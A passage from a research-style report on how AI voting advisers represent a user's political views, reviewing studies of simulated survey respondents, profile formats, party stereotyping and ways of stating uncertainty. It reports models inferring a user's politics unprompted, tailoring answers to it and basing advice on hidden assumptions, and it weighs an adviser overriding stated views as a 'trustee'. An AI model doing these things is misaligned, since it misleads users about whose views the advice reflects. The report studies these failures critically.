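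The profiles improved the predicted spread of answers across the group more than the predictions for individuals. On a measure where 0 means that the predicted and real spreads are identical, GPT 5.4 went from 0.53 with no profile, when it had no information to distinguish 500 people, to 0.31 with the richest one. Politics and values were among the subjects where the predicted spread came closest to the real one.

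Jia and colleagues also sorted the real respondents into groups with similar answers, then did the same with the simulated ones. In nearly every setting, the two groupings matched about as well as they would by chance. So a model can predict more answers correctly and still miss how a person's views fit together. The predictions were also most accurate on questions where most people agree and for people whose answers follow a common pattern. Ana's combination of views is unusual, so she would probably gain less from these profiles than the average respondent.

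### Rewriting the same answers

Each richer profile in the Dutch study also contained more information, so the study can't separate the format from the content. Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, came closer to testing the format alone. They took 100 Americans from a dataset in which each person had answered 500 questions, and had a language model rewrite each person's record under three headings:

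- Background covers who the person is and what they know and believe, including their political beliefs.
- Decision procedure covers how they reason, for example whether they settle for a good option or keep looking for the best one.
- Evaluation covers what they value, including their attitude to risk and what they would pay for things.

For Ana, the first part might record that she drives to work, the second that she judges policies by their effect on pay, and the third that she puts wages first.

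Two small models, GPT-5.4 nano and mini, then predicted answers left out of the record. The structured profile beat the raw survey transcript by 1.27 percentage points on nano and 1.19 on mini, or about one and a half more correct answers out of 120. Ye and colleagues also tested an unstructured profile of the same length, written by the same model from the same transcript. The structured profile beat it by 1.05 points on nano, but the overall difference of 0.57 points on mini could have been chance.

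When Ye and colleagues deleted the headings and left the rest of the text unchanged, accuracy stayed about the same. Letting the model draw bolder inferences while writing the profile didn't reliably help either. Most of the gain came from the part on evaluation, which added 1.44 points on nano and 1.22 on mini when the profile already had the other two parts. The structure may therefore have helped mainly by making the model write down what the person values.

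None of the scored tasks was political. Of the 120 items, 80 tested errors of judgment and 40 asked about buying products at given prices. The advantage over the unstructured profile was concentrated in the pricing items, which makes sense because the evaluation part included what people had said they would pay for other things. All the pricing items belonged to a single task out of 17, and when Ye and colleagues gave every task equal weight, only mini's overall advantage over the raw transcript remained statistically significant. A political version of the evaluation part would have to record priorities and trade-offs between issues, and nobody knows whether it would help as much.

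The wording made a larger difference in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026). Abels and colleagues took people's answers to World Values Survey questions on subjects such as religion, authority and family, and turned each into a short description of the value behind it. In Ana's case, "Ban abortion after 12 weeks: −2" might become "You firmly believe that ending a pregnancy is a woman's own decision." They gave models these descriptions and averaged the predictions over many simulated people in each of ten countries. The descriptions predicted the countries' average answers better than demographic profiles or the raw answers, which the models received as examples of how the person responds.

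Abels and colleagues caution that a model can predict a group's average well without predicting individuals well. Suppose Ana wants less immigration and her neighbor wants more. A model that swaps their views is wrong about both, even though its average is exactly right. The experiment suggests that models can misread bare survey answers, but an adviser that swapped Ana's views with her neighbor's would be useless to them even if the average was right.

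*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) measures how much information about a person is lost in a written description. A language model read examples of each person's ratings and wrote a profile of the values behind them. The profiles kept at least 70% of the useful information in the ratings and were more informative than demographic facts. That is a good result for a short text, but an adviser given the profile instead of the ratings would still lose up to 30% of that information.

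### Learning from other voters' choices

The Brazilian experiment is closer to an adviser's real task because it used policy proposals from an election. During the 2022 presidential campaign, visitors to the website Brazucracia saw pairs of proposals from the programs of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro and picked the one they preferred. The data cover 67 proposals and 8,719 choices by 267 people, an average of about 33 choices per person.

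In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo trained six language models on the choices of half the participants and tested them on the other half. The models predicted which of two proposals each person in the test half had picked, using only a short description of that person with facts such as age, sex, education, location and political orientation. The four models with reported overall scores were right 69% to 77% of the time.

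They compared the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that people always side with the candidate who shares their political orientation. The models did better in 21 of 24 comparisons, which covered left-wing and conservative participants and proposals from each candidate. When left-wing participants picked one of Lula's proposals, for example, every model predicted at least 80% of the choices correctly, against 71% for the rule. The rule can't predict choices when both proposals come from the same candidate, but the models were right 65% to 77% of the time in those cases.

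This is good evidence that party loyalty leaves out a lot that a model can learn. It is weaker evidence about how to represent one person, because the profiles in this test were sparse and the models' advantage came from data on other Brazilians' choices. Some proposals are more popular than others, and a model that had learned only this could beat the bundle rule without using anything distinctive about the person. Always picking the more popular proposal would be a harder baseline.

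A person's own choices probably add information beyond demographic facts. Gudiño and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to predict additional choices by people whose other choices were in the training data. These predictions improved the estimate of the whole group's preferences more than predictions for new people based on demographic facts. The researchers suggest that the person's own choices made the difference. A model that was instead given a summary of the favorite candidate's proposals for each participant was less accurate than the trained model, at least for the group as a whole.

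The models are old, and newer ones may not share some of their weaknesses. Reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's answer, and in some cases the answer stayed the same less than 70% of the time. All six models predicted left-wing and college-educated participants better than others, even after Gudiño and colleagues balanced the training data. An adviser with that flaw would serve some voters worse than others, even if it did well on average.

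### Five descriptions of 1,052 Americans

The most informative comparison is in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). In 2024, an AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, asking for their life story and their views on current issues and following up on their replies. The same people wrote a short paragraph about themselves, answered the General Social Survey (a long-running questionnaire on politics, religion, family and other topics), took a personality test and played economic games for money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

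The researchers first ran the simulations with GPT-4o and have since repeated them with Claude Opus 5.5. The model predicted each person's survey answers from one of five profiles. A side test used a summary of the interview instead. Profiles that included survey answers left out the questions the model had to predict. The last column below shows how much each profile closed the gap between always guessing the most common answer and the person's own consistency over two weeks.

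| What the model read | Answers predicted correctly | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| None (most common answer) | 59.3% | 0% |
| Self-written paragraph | 59.7% | 2% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 5% |
| Summary of the interview | 68.7% | 47% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 50% |
| Full interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

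The paragraph's poor result is only limited evidence against free text, because participants wrote about their background and personality, not specifically about politics. Scott Alexander's paragraph was a much better source for a political adviser because he wrote it for that purpose. The demographic profile also did little better than predicting the most common answer. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that predictions about retirement were closer to the average when they were based on seven demographic facts than when they were based on about 175 survey answers.

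People's consistency when asked the same question twice is a sensible benchmark for a model's accuracy, but not an upper limit. Both answers contain some noise, so a model that perfectly represented a person's settled view could predict their first answer better than their second answer does.

The interview and the survey did equally well overall. The survey did better on the sections about attitudes, and the interview did better on work, religion, class and well-being. Combining them added more than three points, so each contained information the other lacked. For Ana, this suggests keeping both her issue positions and her own account of why she holds them.

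The format also affected how much accuracy varied between ideological groups. With demographic facts, the model was 7.9 points more accurate for the group it predicted best than for the group it predicted worst. Survey answers cut this gap to 4.5 points, slightly less than the 5.2-point difference in how consistent the groups themselves were. The interview alone left a gap of 6.9 points, which wasn't reliably smaller than the gap with demographic facts. Even with both the interview and the survey, the model overstated how closely people's attitudes followed their ideology, with an average correlation of 0.38 instead of 0.26. It could therefore still make someone like Ana look more orthodox than she is.

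As in Brazil, training on other people's answers helped. A smaller open model scored 69.0% with the combined profile, and 75.2% after training on other participants' answers to the same questions. With demographic facts alone, the trained model reached only 62.2%. A conventional statistical model with no language model scored 72.6%, about the same as Claude Opus 5.5 with the combined profile. But the statistical model needed other people's answers to each question, so a language model has an advantage on a new ballot measure that nobody has voted on yet.

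Richer profiles didn't improve predictions of what people did in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographic facts, 0.29 with the interview and survey, and 0.28 when predicting the average choice for everyone. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when money is at stake. Voting lies between stating an opinion and spending your own money, so it isn't obvious which result is the better guide to ballot advice.

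### An interview without the relevant evidence

A similar profile failed completely in a smaller experiment. In Su, Liu and Hu (2026), *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, an AI interviewed 46 adults in writing for about an hour. It asked ten open questions on psychological themes, then three to five follow-ups based on the answers, and wrote a summary. The participants then answered 25 questions about everyday dilemmas, such as how to divide money or what to do when two obligations conflict.

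GPT-5 correctly predicted 39.5% of the answers from the ten core replies, 40.0% from the full transcript and 38.8% from the summary. With no information about the person, it got 39.2%, and always choosing the other participants' most common answer got 40.7%. The sample was small, but large enough that an improvement of more than about three points is unlikely. Tailored follow-up questions did no better than four fixed ones (40.2% against 39.4% for the 26 people who answered both kinds).

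To find out why, Su and colleagues had another model examine 453 wrong predictions made from the full transcripts. For 85% of them, it found nothing in the transcript to distinguish the person's choice from the alternatives. The interviews did contain information about personality. One of the model's two guesses at a person's type under Myers-Briggs, a popular personality classification, was right for 54% of people, up from 33%. A person might describe years of caring for a sick parent, which suggests compassion, without revealing whether they would pay a higher tax to fund home care.

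Park's interviews contained much more information relevant to the survey questions. They included the answers to about one in ten questions and some basis for inferring about four in ten more. They were also longer and covered current issues. So the success of one interview format is weak evidence about how well another will work, unless both cover the kind of decision the adviser will face. For a ballot, asking Ana how she voted on an earlier bond measure would probably help more than asking for her life story.

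### Why summaries win in some studies and lose in others

The results on summaries seem to conflict. Structured profiles did better than raw transcripts in Ye's test, and value descriptions did better than raw answers in Abels'. But Park's summary did slightly worse than the full interview, and Su's summary made no reliable difference. Ye and colleagues also note that an earlier summary, written from the same 500-question survey they used, did worse than the full transcript.

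In principle, a summary can never be better than the record behind it. Call the person's vote Y, the full record R, and a summary written only from that record S. Information theory then guarantees:

I(Y; S) ≤ I(Y; R)

Here, I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. The model that writes the summary may have a lot of information about politics, but its only information about Ana comes from her record.

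The guarantee holds only for a perfect reader, which a language model isn't, so a summary can work better than the original by making information easier to use. In the VISTA experiment, Llama used much less of the information in people's answers than a statistical model did. Ye's two models were also small, and the transcript they read was very long. Claude Opus 5.5, which is much stronger, lost 0.7 points when Park and colleagues replaced the interview with a summary. Nobody has varied model strength and format together on political questions, but this pattern suggests that summaries should become less useful as models improve.

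How much can be cut also depends on the source. People repeat themselves when they speak, so much of an interview can be removed with little loss of accuracy. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, which kept about three-quarters of the improvement over always predicting the most common answer. Ana's six issue positions don't repeat each other, and removing 80% of them would leave roughly one.

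A summary also has to be written before anyone knows what the adviser will need. Suppose a model condenses Ana's answers to "left-wing on pay, conservative on immigration and crime, skeptical of climate taxes". This is accurate and would help with a measure about overtime pay. But if the next measure concerns public funding for abortion clinics, the summary doesn't help, although abortion is one of her three strongest views. A system that searches her original answers after reading the measure would find her −2 on abortion. The best Dutch profiles worked this way, and it probably explains why adding past answers to the summary helped a little.

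Finally, Abels and colleagues measured country averages, where mistakes about individuals can cancel out, while the other studies measured individual answers. A wording that moves a simulated population closer to the real one may not improve predictions about individual voters.

An adviser can keep both a short summary for general guidance and the full record for searching, which is easy when the record is only a few pages long. Any view the summary leaves out is then still in the record, though the summary might lead the model to give that view too little weight.

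### Comparing all four political profiles

No published study appears to have given one model the same voters' ideal points, moral-foundations profiles, issue-position vectors and free-text profiles, and compared how well the advice based on each matched the voters' own votes. The closest is Park's experiment, which compared survey answers, similar to a long issue-position vector, with an interview and a self-written paragraph. It included no ideal points or moral-foundations scores, and it tested whether the model could predict survey answers, not whether it could recommend the vote a person would choose after reading a proposal.

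A direct test could use 20 real ballot measures from other states or past years. Participants would read and vote on each measure without AI advice, then vote again two weeks later to show how consistent they are. They would also answer enough yes-or-no policy questions to estimate an ideal point, complete the 36-item moral-foundations questionnaire, give positions and priorities on a list of issues, and write a paragraph about their politics. Half should vote before giving this information and half afterwards, because answering questions for an hour could change how people vote, and reading the measures could change what they write.

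None of the profiles should contain the answers to the test questions. Park and colleagues checked all 54,694 pairs of survey and interview questions for overlap and dropped 27 survey questions as a result. A political test would need a similar check. If rent control appears in both the issue list and one of the measures, the vector will perform best simply because it already contains the answer.

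The experiment would also have to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the information. One comparison could convert a single set of issue answers into an ideal point, a list of numbers and a written description, so that any difference in accuracy comes from the encoding. It couldn't include moral-foundations scores, which need their own questionnaire. A second comparison could allow every method the same amount of the voter's time, say 15 minutes, to gather whatever information that method requires. This would be more useful to someone building an adviser, because people won't sit through a two-hour interview before every election. Park's participants were paid $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and games.

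A chatbot may also fail to interpret a bare score such as "ideal point: 0.1", and so give poor advice even when the score contains useful information. The researchers could check for this by also giving each profile to a statistical model trained on other participants' votes. If the statistical model did well with ideal points and the chatbot did badly, the remedy would be to explain the score better.

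Each profile would need four baselines: the majority's vote, the recommendation of the voter's party, the model's answer with no profile, and its answer with another person's profile. The study should report results separately for loyal partisans and people with mixed views, because an ideal point might do nearly as well as an interview for the first group and much worse for the second. Recruiting extra people like Ana would make the second group large enough to test this.

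The test wouldn't have to be very large. Suppose that, for any two profiles, the adviser is right with one and wrong with the other on 20% of decisions. Detecting a two-percentage-point difference in accuracy with 80% probability would then take about 2.8² × 0.2 / 0.02², or 3,900 decisions, which is about 200 voters with 20 measures each. Comparing all six pairs of profiles calls for a stricter standard of evidence and about 300 voters. The test would need more voters if the adviser's mistakes cluster in certain people, as the Dutch and Brazilian results suggest they would, but Park and colleagues have already recruited more than 900 people for a longer study.

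## How models fill the gaps in a sparse political profile

Suppose a profile contains only a party label, the ballot includes a carbon tax, and 70% of that party's supporters favor such taxes. A model that has an accurate figure for the group but always picks the most likely answer will predict that every supporter favors the tax, and will be wrong about 30% of them.

Picking the most likely answer is the best way to guess one person's view. If 70% of people with the same profile support a policy, predicting support for all of them is right 70% of the time. Predicting support for a random 70% of them would give the right total for the group, but would match individual views only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. So a method that imitates a public well can be worse at advising one person. The guess causes harm when the adviser treats it as something the person said. The 30% who don't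 support the policy then get advice based on a view they don't hold, and they may not be told that the model supplied it.

A model can also be wrong about the group average. If only 45% of the party's supporters favor carbon taxes but the model estimates 60%, it will predict that every supporter favors them and be wrong about 55%. With better information about the party, it would predict that every supporter opposes them and be wrong about 45%. A more accurate average couldn't reduce the error further, because an average doesn't identify which supporters are the exceptions.

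### How much a label decides

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng measured how far models exaggerate the link between a person's group and their answers. They gave four Claude and Llama models the age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party of real Americans, and had the models predict these people's answers to ten questions from the General Social Survey. They ran a similar test on 16 questions from the World Values Survey, covering 63 countries. For each question and type of group, they calculated the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains:

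η² = variation between groups / total variation

This is 0 if every group has the same average answer, and 1 if the groups differ but everyone within a group answers alike. Their "stereotyping index" is the model's η² minus the η² of real people. Here is how it works for a yes-or-no question and two parties of equal size:

| | Party 1: yes | Party 2: yes | η² | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 70% | 30% | 0.16 | |
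| Model that picks the likeliest answer | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Model that exaggerates the averages but varies its answers | 90% | 10% | 0.64 | 0.48 |

Both kinds of error raise the index, so a high value doesn't reveal which one a model made.

Political views explained about 10% of the real variation in attitudes to gender roles but 60–69% of the simulated variation, and the index was at least 0.5. For confidence in banks, they explained about 1.5% of the real variation and up to 67% of the simulated variation. These were extreme cases. On the American survey, the median index was between 0.03 and 0.10, depending on the model and prompt. A typical guess therefore exaggerates the group's influence only modestly, but an adviser can't easily identify the questions, like the one about banks, where the exaggeration is large.

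The researchers also asked the models to give a probability for each answer instead of a single prediction. This brought the overall spread of answers on the American survey much closer to the real one, so the models have better information about the public than their single answers suggest. But the index didn't reliably fall, and for both Claude models it rose slightly, so always picking the most likely answer can't be the whole explanation. The models probably also put the groups too far apart.

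Larger models did no better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a higher index than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and the larger Llama model generally had a higher index than the smaller one. Newer models can be even worse. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min tested GPT-6.1 Sol in October 2026 and found that party identification explained 7.6 times as much of the variation in its answers as in real people's. For two smaller open models, it explained 2.5 to 4.3 times as much. However, GPT-6.1 Sol answered all the questions for each person at once, which may have made its answers more consistent.

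### A lookup table and a wrong target

Chen and colleagues compared the language models with a table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. If a combination is too rare, the table uses a broader group. On the American questions, the table was right 58.9% of the time. The best language model tied with it, and the worst was nine points lower. Logistic regression, a standard statistical model, reached 62.2%. On the international questions, the table scored about 39%, and the language models were 11 to 22 points lower.

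The table also guesses by group, so its single answers would have a high stereotyping index if they were treated as a simulated public. But its counts show how many exceptions to expect, which a chatbot's prediction alone doesn't. Like the statistical models in earlier tests, though, the table needs other people's answers to the same question.

One test measured how the exaggeration affects decisions by using the models to choose which group a campaign or company should target. Sonnet inflated the typical gap between groups to 2.3 times its real size on the American survey and 2.5 times on the international one. It picked the wrong group as the most extreme in 50% of the American cases and 72% of the international ones. Sometimes its answers showed a large division where there was almost none. Real people with different levels of education differed by less than five points on whether the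 government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone, but in Sonnet's answers they differed by 74 points.

An adviser chooses for one person instead of a group, but it could rely on the same false connection. On a measure to expand public services, it might give opposite advice to two people who differ only in education, although education barely predicts people's views on public services.

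### Missing combinations of views

When a model derives many answers from the same label, those answers also become too closely linked. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. They measured constraint, or how closely answers are linked, partly by the share of variation that the strongest pattern in the answers explains. The simulated people were substantially more constrained than the real ones. Controlling for demographic traits reduced constraint much more in the models than in the survey, which suggests that those traits were producing many of the links in the models' answers.

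The models also gave the strongest pattern too much weight and missed weaker ones. In politics the strongest pattern is usually the left-right line, but Lauderdale and colleagues estimate that it accounts for only about a seventh of the variation in citizens' views. A weaker pattern might connect support for higher wages with support for less immigration. A model that misses that pattern would be more likely to treat Ana's +2 on the minimum wage as evidence that she opposes cutting immigration.

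Removing party labels from the profile would not solve this. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, gave models the profiles of 14,000 real people from 28 European countries. Each profile listed the person's country, nine facts about their life and 21 personal values, such as the importance of following traditions, but not their party or ideology. The models then answered 15 questions on subjects including immigration, redistribution, climate and trust.

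The profiles explained 19% of the variation in the real people's answers. They produced 2.4 times as much variation in GPT-5-mini's answers and 3.2 times as much in Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Careless survey answering can't explain this difference. Even if half the variation in people's answers were noise, GPT-5-mini's answers would still be more than twice as predictable from the profile as people's answers.

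To count the independent patterns in the answers, Suchecki and Florès used a formula called the participation ratio:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ₁₅)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ₁₅²)

Each λ is the strength of one pattern in the correlations between the 15 questions. The ratio is 15 if the questions are all uncorrelated and 1 if they are all perfectly correlated. It was 9.7 for the real people, 5.3 for GPT-5-mini and 5.0 for Gemini, so the models' answers differed in about half as many independent ways as real people's.

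In another experiment, they made profiles sparser by removing, for each question, the three attributes that most affected GPT-5-mini's answers. The answers became less varied on average, with the share of people given the most common answer rising from 45% to 55%, though on some questions the answers became more varied. In an earlier version, they removed only the most influential attribute, and the second most influential then became the most influential on 13 of the 15 questions.

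This is expected of a model that picks the likeliest answer. When profiles contain less to distinguish people, the model gives more of them the same answer, and that answer looks just as definite as before. If Ana's profile omitted her views on wages, the adviser's guesses might depend more on the fact that she drives to work, without sounding any less sure.

### When the group average is wrong

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, tested the other error. They asked six models where the Democratic and Republican parties stand on ten issues, mostly on seven-point scales, and compared the answers with where the parties' supporters placed themselves. They describe the exaggeration with a number γ:

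Predicted Republican average = (1 + γ) × real Republican average − γ × real Democratic average

If γ is 0, the prediction is accurate. A positive γ pushes the prediction away from the other party. Suppose Republicans really average 4.5 on an issue and Democrats 3.5. The average values of γ would then give these predictions:

| Who predicted | γ | Predicted Republican average |
|---|---|---|
| Human survey respondents | 0.44 | 4.9 |
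| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 5.4 |
| GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro | 1.66 | 6.2 |

People exaggerate too, but these models exaggerated more. The values varied widely between issues, and the models are now several generations old. The comparison may also overstate the error, because the question was about the party while the benchmark was its supporters, and a party's platform can be more extreme than its voters. But the human respondents answered the same question, so this can't explain why the models exaggerated more.

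Adding an explicit political label to a profile can change a model's answers substantially. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had seven models answer the Political Compass Test as 200,000 invented people, then again with a label added to each description. "Right leaning authoritarian" moved Qwen2.5-72B by 5.6 points on the 20-point economic axis and 6.9 on the social axis, but moved the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B by only 1.6 and 1.4. A left-libertarian label had less effect on the larger models, probably because most of their answers were already left-libertarian. A label should affect the answers, and without real people for comparison the experiment can't show whether these shifts are too large. But the results make it more plausible that Claude read too much into the word "liberal", as Scott Alexander suspected.

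Both errors appear in a Korean study of more recent models. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, gave 640 invented Koreans eight policy questions with two options each, and compared their answers with national surveys. These are three of the results for GPT-6 Sol:

| Subject of the question | Real people choosing the first option | Simulated people choosing it |
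|---|---|---|
| Work and family | 61% | 100% |
| Housing | 53% | 98% |
| Economic support | 56% | 11% |

The model turned a majority into near unanimity on housing and on work and family. On economic support, it put most people on the wrong side, so it would probably guess wrong even for a user with typical views. Within demographic groups, the simulated and real shares differed by 29 points on average.

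The model was no better at predicting how groups differ. When the surveys showed that one group favored an option more than another group did, the simulated groups differed in the same direction in 49 of 110 comparisons and in the opposite direction in 51. The other 10 were ties. Two simulated people of the same sex, age, education level and region chose the same pair of options 46–47% of the time when given the original questionnaire, compared with 4–8% for two real people.

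A full narrative about the person worked no better than four demographic facts. The average gap from the surveys was 41 points with no information about the person, 30 with the four facts, and 31 with the narrative.

### The users an adviser serves worst

Suppose an adviser knows only a user's party, and 70% of the party's supporters take its side on each of five measures. If the adviser always predicts the party's position, it gets an average of 3.5 measures right per user. If supporters' positions on the measures are independent, the adviser is right on all five for about one in six users and on two or fewer for another one in six. In reality, supporters who agree with the party on one measure may be more likely to agree with it on others, which would put more users at both extremes.

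If Ana called herself a Democrat, she would be in the second group, because the party line predicts only two of her five views on issues other than wages. A libertarian who wants open borders and low taxes, or a religious voter who opposes both abortion and the death penalty, could be served just as badly.

Models are also at risk of wrongly filling gaps in the profiles of people who rarely follow politics, because these people's views tend to be less constrained, meaning that their position on one issue is a weaker guide to their positions on others. In the surveys that Bang and colleagues used, weaker partisans were at least as consistent as stronger ones when asked the same questions again, which suggests that an adviser should not dismiss their departures from the party line as passing moods.

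### Simulated respondents and real users

Most of this evidence comes from models imitating survey respondents, which differs from giving advice in two ways. An adviser needs the right answer for one person rather than the right variety of answers across a population, so some of the failures above matter less for advice. A real user can also correct a wrong guess. If a chatbot tells Ana that she will probably oppose a candidate's plan to cut immigration, she can say in a sentence that she supports it.

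But she can't object to the guess unless she sees it, and she can't tell from "Vote no on Measure F" that the adviser assumed anything about immigration. Even if the adviser gives its reasons, someone who wants help with a long ballot may not read them for every recommendation. She also needs to have a view already. On an obscure measure about pension accounting, she may have asked for advice because she can't judge whether the answer fits her politics.

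A model can start filling gaps before the user has said anything about politics. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) reports that two widely used models could identify people's political alignment from posts on Debate.org and Reddit, including posts that weren't explicitly political. According to *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), ChatGPT adjusts its answers to fit the political views it infers. A user who never mentioned a party could therefore get advice based on an inferred party label, with no statement of their own to correct.

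A wrong guess is harder to catch once a model has written it into a stored profile. In a case study in *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026), a model-written profile stated that the user preferred experienced leaders to charisma or populism, although the examples behind it favored a charismatic, fairly young candidate and economic populism. Another profile of the same user, written by the small model Qwen3-8B, was close to a generic description of someone interested in politics and omitted what the user firmly rejected. An adviser that read only the profile could not detect such errors, though it is unclear from one case how common they are.

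Zilinsky's test of one-sentence profiles is the clearest sign that the pattern carries over to advice. All 700 recommendations went to the person's stated side, including those for people who said they typically, but not always, agreed with their party. The usual party may well have been the best guess for each of them, but some real people who describe themselves that way would vote for the other one. Nobody seems to have measured how often users spot and correct such guesses. An experiment could base advice on a wrong assumption, disclose that assumption to only some users, and compare how many in each group follow the recommendation.

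### More answers from the person

The obvious remedy is to give the model a fuller profile. People's own survey answers and interviews can improve predictions considerably, as the previous section showed, and they also reduce the distortions described here. Park and colleagues report that these richer profiles reduced the difference between simulated and real people by a median of 53.5% on a set of distortions known from earlier research.

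Suchecki and Florès cite less encouraging results. In Florès's analysis of a dataset of "digital twins", models given 500 of each person's answers had an accuracy of 0.757, while models given only demographic facts had 0.765. A larger study of the same kind of twins found an accuracy of 0.748 with the full profile and 0.746 with demographics, a difference that could be due to chance. Florès has no obvious interest in showing that synthetic survey samples fail, since he founded a company that sells them.

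The models had to predict different things, which may explain much of the conflict. A person's answers probably help most when they are closely related to the decision being predicted.

An adviser's prompt should also restate a user's stored answer whenever its subject comes up. In Jang and colleagues' simulated debates, about half the participants changed sides over three rounds when the prompt didn't restate their starting positions. Restating the position in one line sharply reduced these changes in all six models.

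### Telling the model to avoid stereotypes

Developers can also instruct a model not to assume that a user follows the party line. Jeoung and colleagues tried warning models about stereotypes, asking them for reasons, and having them revise their first answers. These prompts usually reduced exaggeration. On their measure, GPT-4's score fell from 115 to between 25 and 33, compared with 18 for the real answers. Such prompts could help with an exaggerated group average, but they give the model no information about which users are exceptions.

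A model can also replace a stereotype with random variation. Bang and colleagues tested instructions to avoid party stereotypes, invented life stories, and a higher "temperature", a setting that makes a model's choices more random. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, these remedies weakened the excessive links between issues but made the simulated people unreliable. They switched sides on an issue in 15–18% of cases, compared with 8.1% for real people over ten days. An adviser that did this might give Ana a less orthodox recommendation on Tuesday than on Monday, and neither would be more likely to reflect her actual departures from the party line.

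### A label with exceptions

Bang and colleagues' own method gives each simulated person lasting differences from their party. A profile starts with demographic facts, party and ideology. It then adds three things:

- **Political engagement:** whether the person follows politics closely, somewhat or rarely.
- **Value priorities:** how important six values are to the person, including tradition, security and fairness.
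- **Issue deviations:** whether the person is more liberal or more conservative than people with similar politics on each of several issues.

The program draws each person's deviations from their party at random, but highly engaged people get none. Moderately engaged people match their party on 48% of issues, and the least engaged on only 19%. One example is a strong Democrat who rarely follows politics and is noticeably more liberal than similar people on bank regulation but noticeably more conservative on taxes. The method then makes each person's answers more consistent and adjusts the totals to match published survey results.

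The researchers tested the method with two open models on three American surveys. When they compared methods at the same level of consistency, theirs reproduced the correlations between issues best in all six combinations of model and survey. Adding irrelevant details such as hobbies did not produce the same improvement, so the gain didn't come simply from a longer prompt. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the method did better than the alternatives when the researchers adjusted the totals for the whole public, but worse when they adjusted them separately for each party.

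Because the deviations are random, an adviser can't learn anything about Ana from this method. But the format would suit a real profile if the deviations came from her own answers. "A Democrat who is noticeably more conservative than most on immigration, and somewhat more conservative on policing and climate taxes" is only a little longer than a party label, and it corrects the three worst guesses an adviser would make from the label alone.

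The profile would still need to cover each area separately, because Bang and colleagues found that stated deviations didn't carry over to issues missing from the profile. This is partly reassuring, since a person's deviation on immigration shouldn't automatically change the model's guess about housing. But it also means that listing a few deviations won't lead the model to predict others.

### Asking the user and stating uncertainty

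Some gaps matter much more than others, so an adviser doesn't have to ask about everything. Suppose it faces ten measures and has a 95% chance of guessing the user's view correctly on four of them, 70% on another four, and 55% on the last two. If it guesses every time, it will get 7.7 right on average. Asking about the two least certain measures raises this to 8.6, and also asking about the next four raises it to 9.8, assuming the user's answers match how they would vote after reading the measures. Each of the first two questions adds 0.45 correct recommendations on average and each of the next four adds 0.3, while asking about the remaining four would add only 0.05 each.

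This works only if the adviser can identify which guesses are weak. A model that links issues too closely will assign high confidence to weak guesses, so the adviser may never ask about those issues. A safer rule would be to ask about issues on which surveys show that people with the same political label disagree, even when the model's estimated uncertainty is low.

There is some evidence that models can give useful probabilities when asked for them. Chen and colleagues scored models on the probability they gave to the answer each person chose. Sonnet's score on the American survey was equivalent to giving that answer a 43% chance every time, compared with 44% for the lookup table. On the international questions, the figures were 15% and 16%. So Sonnet's probabilities were almost as informative as the table's, even where its single answers were much worse. Smaller models were less dependable,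 and Llama 3.1 8B failed to return usable probabilities for 85% of the international questions.

An adviser could tell Ana that it has assumed she opposes cutting immigration, that about three in ten people with her stated views disagree, and that the other candidate would be the better match if she is one of them.

The stated probability should also reflect how easily the guess changes. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, about 10% of the Claude models' predictions on the American survey changed. An adviser could run the same check before answering and ask the user if the guess changes.

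## Repeating a person's views or judging their interests

Even when a profile contains a person's view on an issue, an adviser has to decide whether to follow it. Suppose Ana's ballot includes a carbon tax that would add $160 a year to her gasoline costs and pay every adult a $200 annual rebate. Her issue-position vector has −1 for a carbon tax, so a delegate, which repeats the person's expressed views, would recommend voting no. A trustee, which judges what would serve the person's interests, might recommend voting yes because she would come out $40 ahead. Either recommendation could be the faithful one, depending on how Ana would vote after reading the proposal, and the rebate might change her mind.

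### Burke's argument

Edmund Burke made the best-known case for trustees in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* on November 3, 1774. The city had just elected him to Parliament alongside a colleague who accepted that voters could give their representatives binding instructions. Burke replied that voters' wishes should carry great weight, but that a representative also owes them his judgment and betrays them if he gives it up. He objected that instructions settle a question before anyone has debated it, and leave the decision to people who may be 300 miles from the arguments. He also said that a member of Parliament should serve the whole nation, even against the interests of his own district.

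Neither argument fully applies to an AI adviser. A chatbot can explain the arguments about a carbon tax to Ana before she decides, whereas Burke's voters were 300 miles from the debate. The chatbot also advises one person rather than a nation. Burke's point about debate fits better when an agent casts the vote itself, as in the Stanford class, because the person may never see the proposal.

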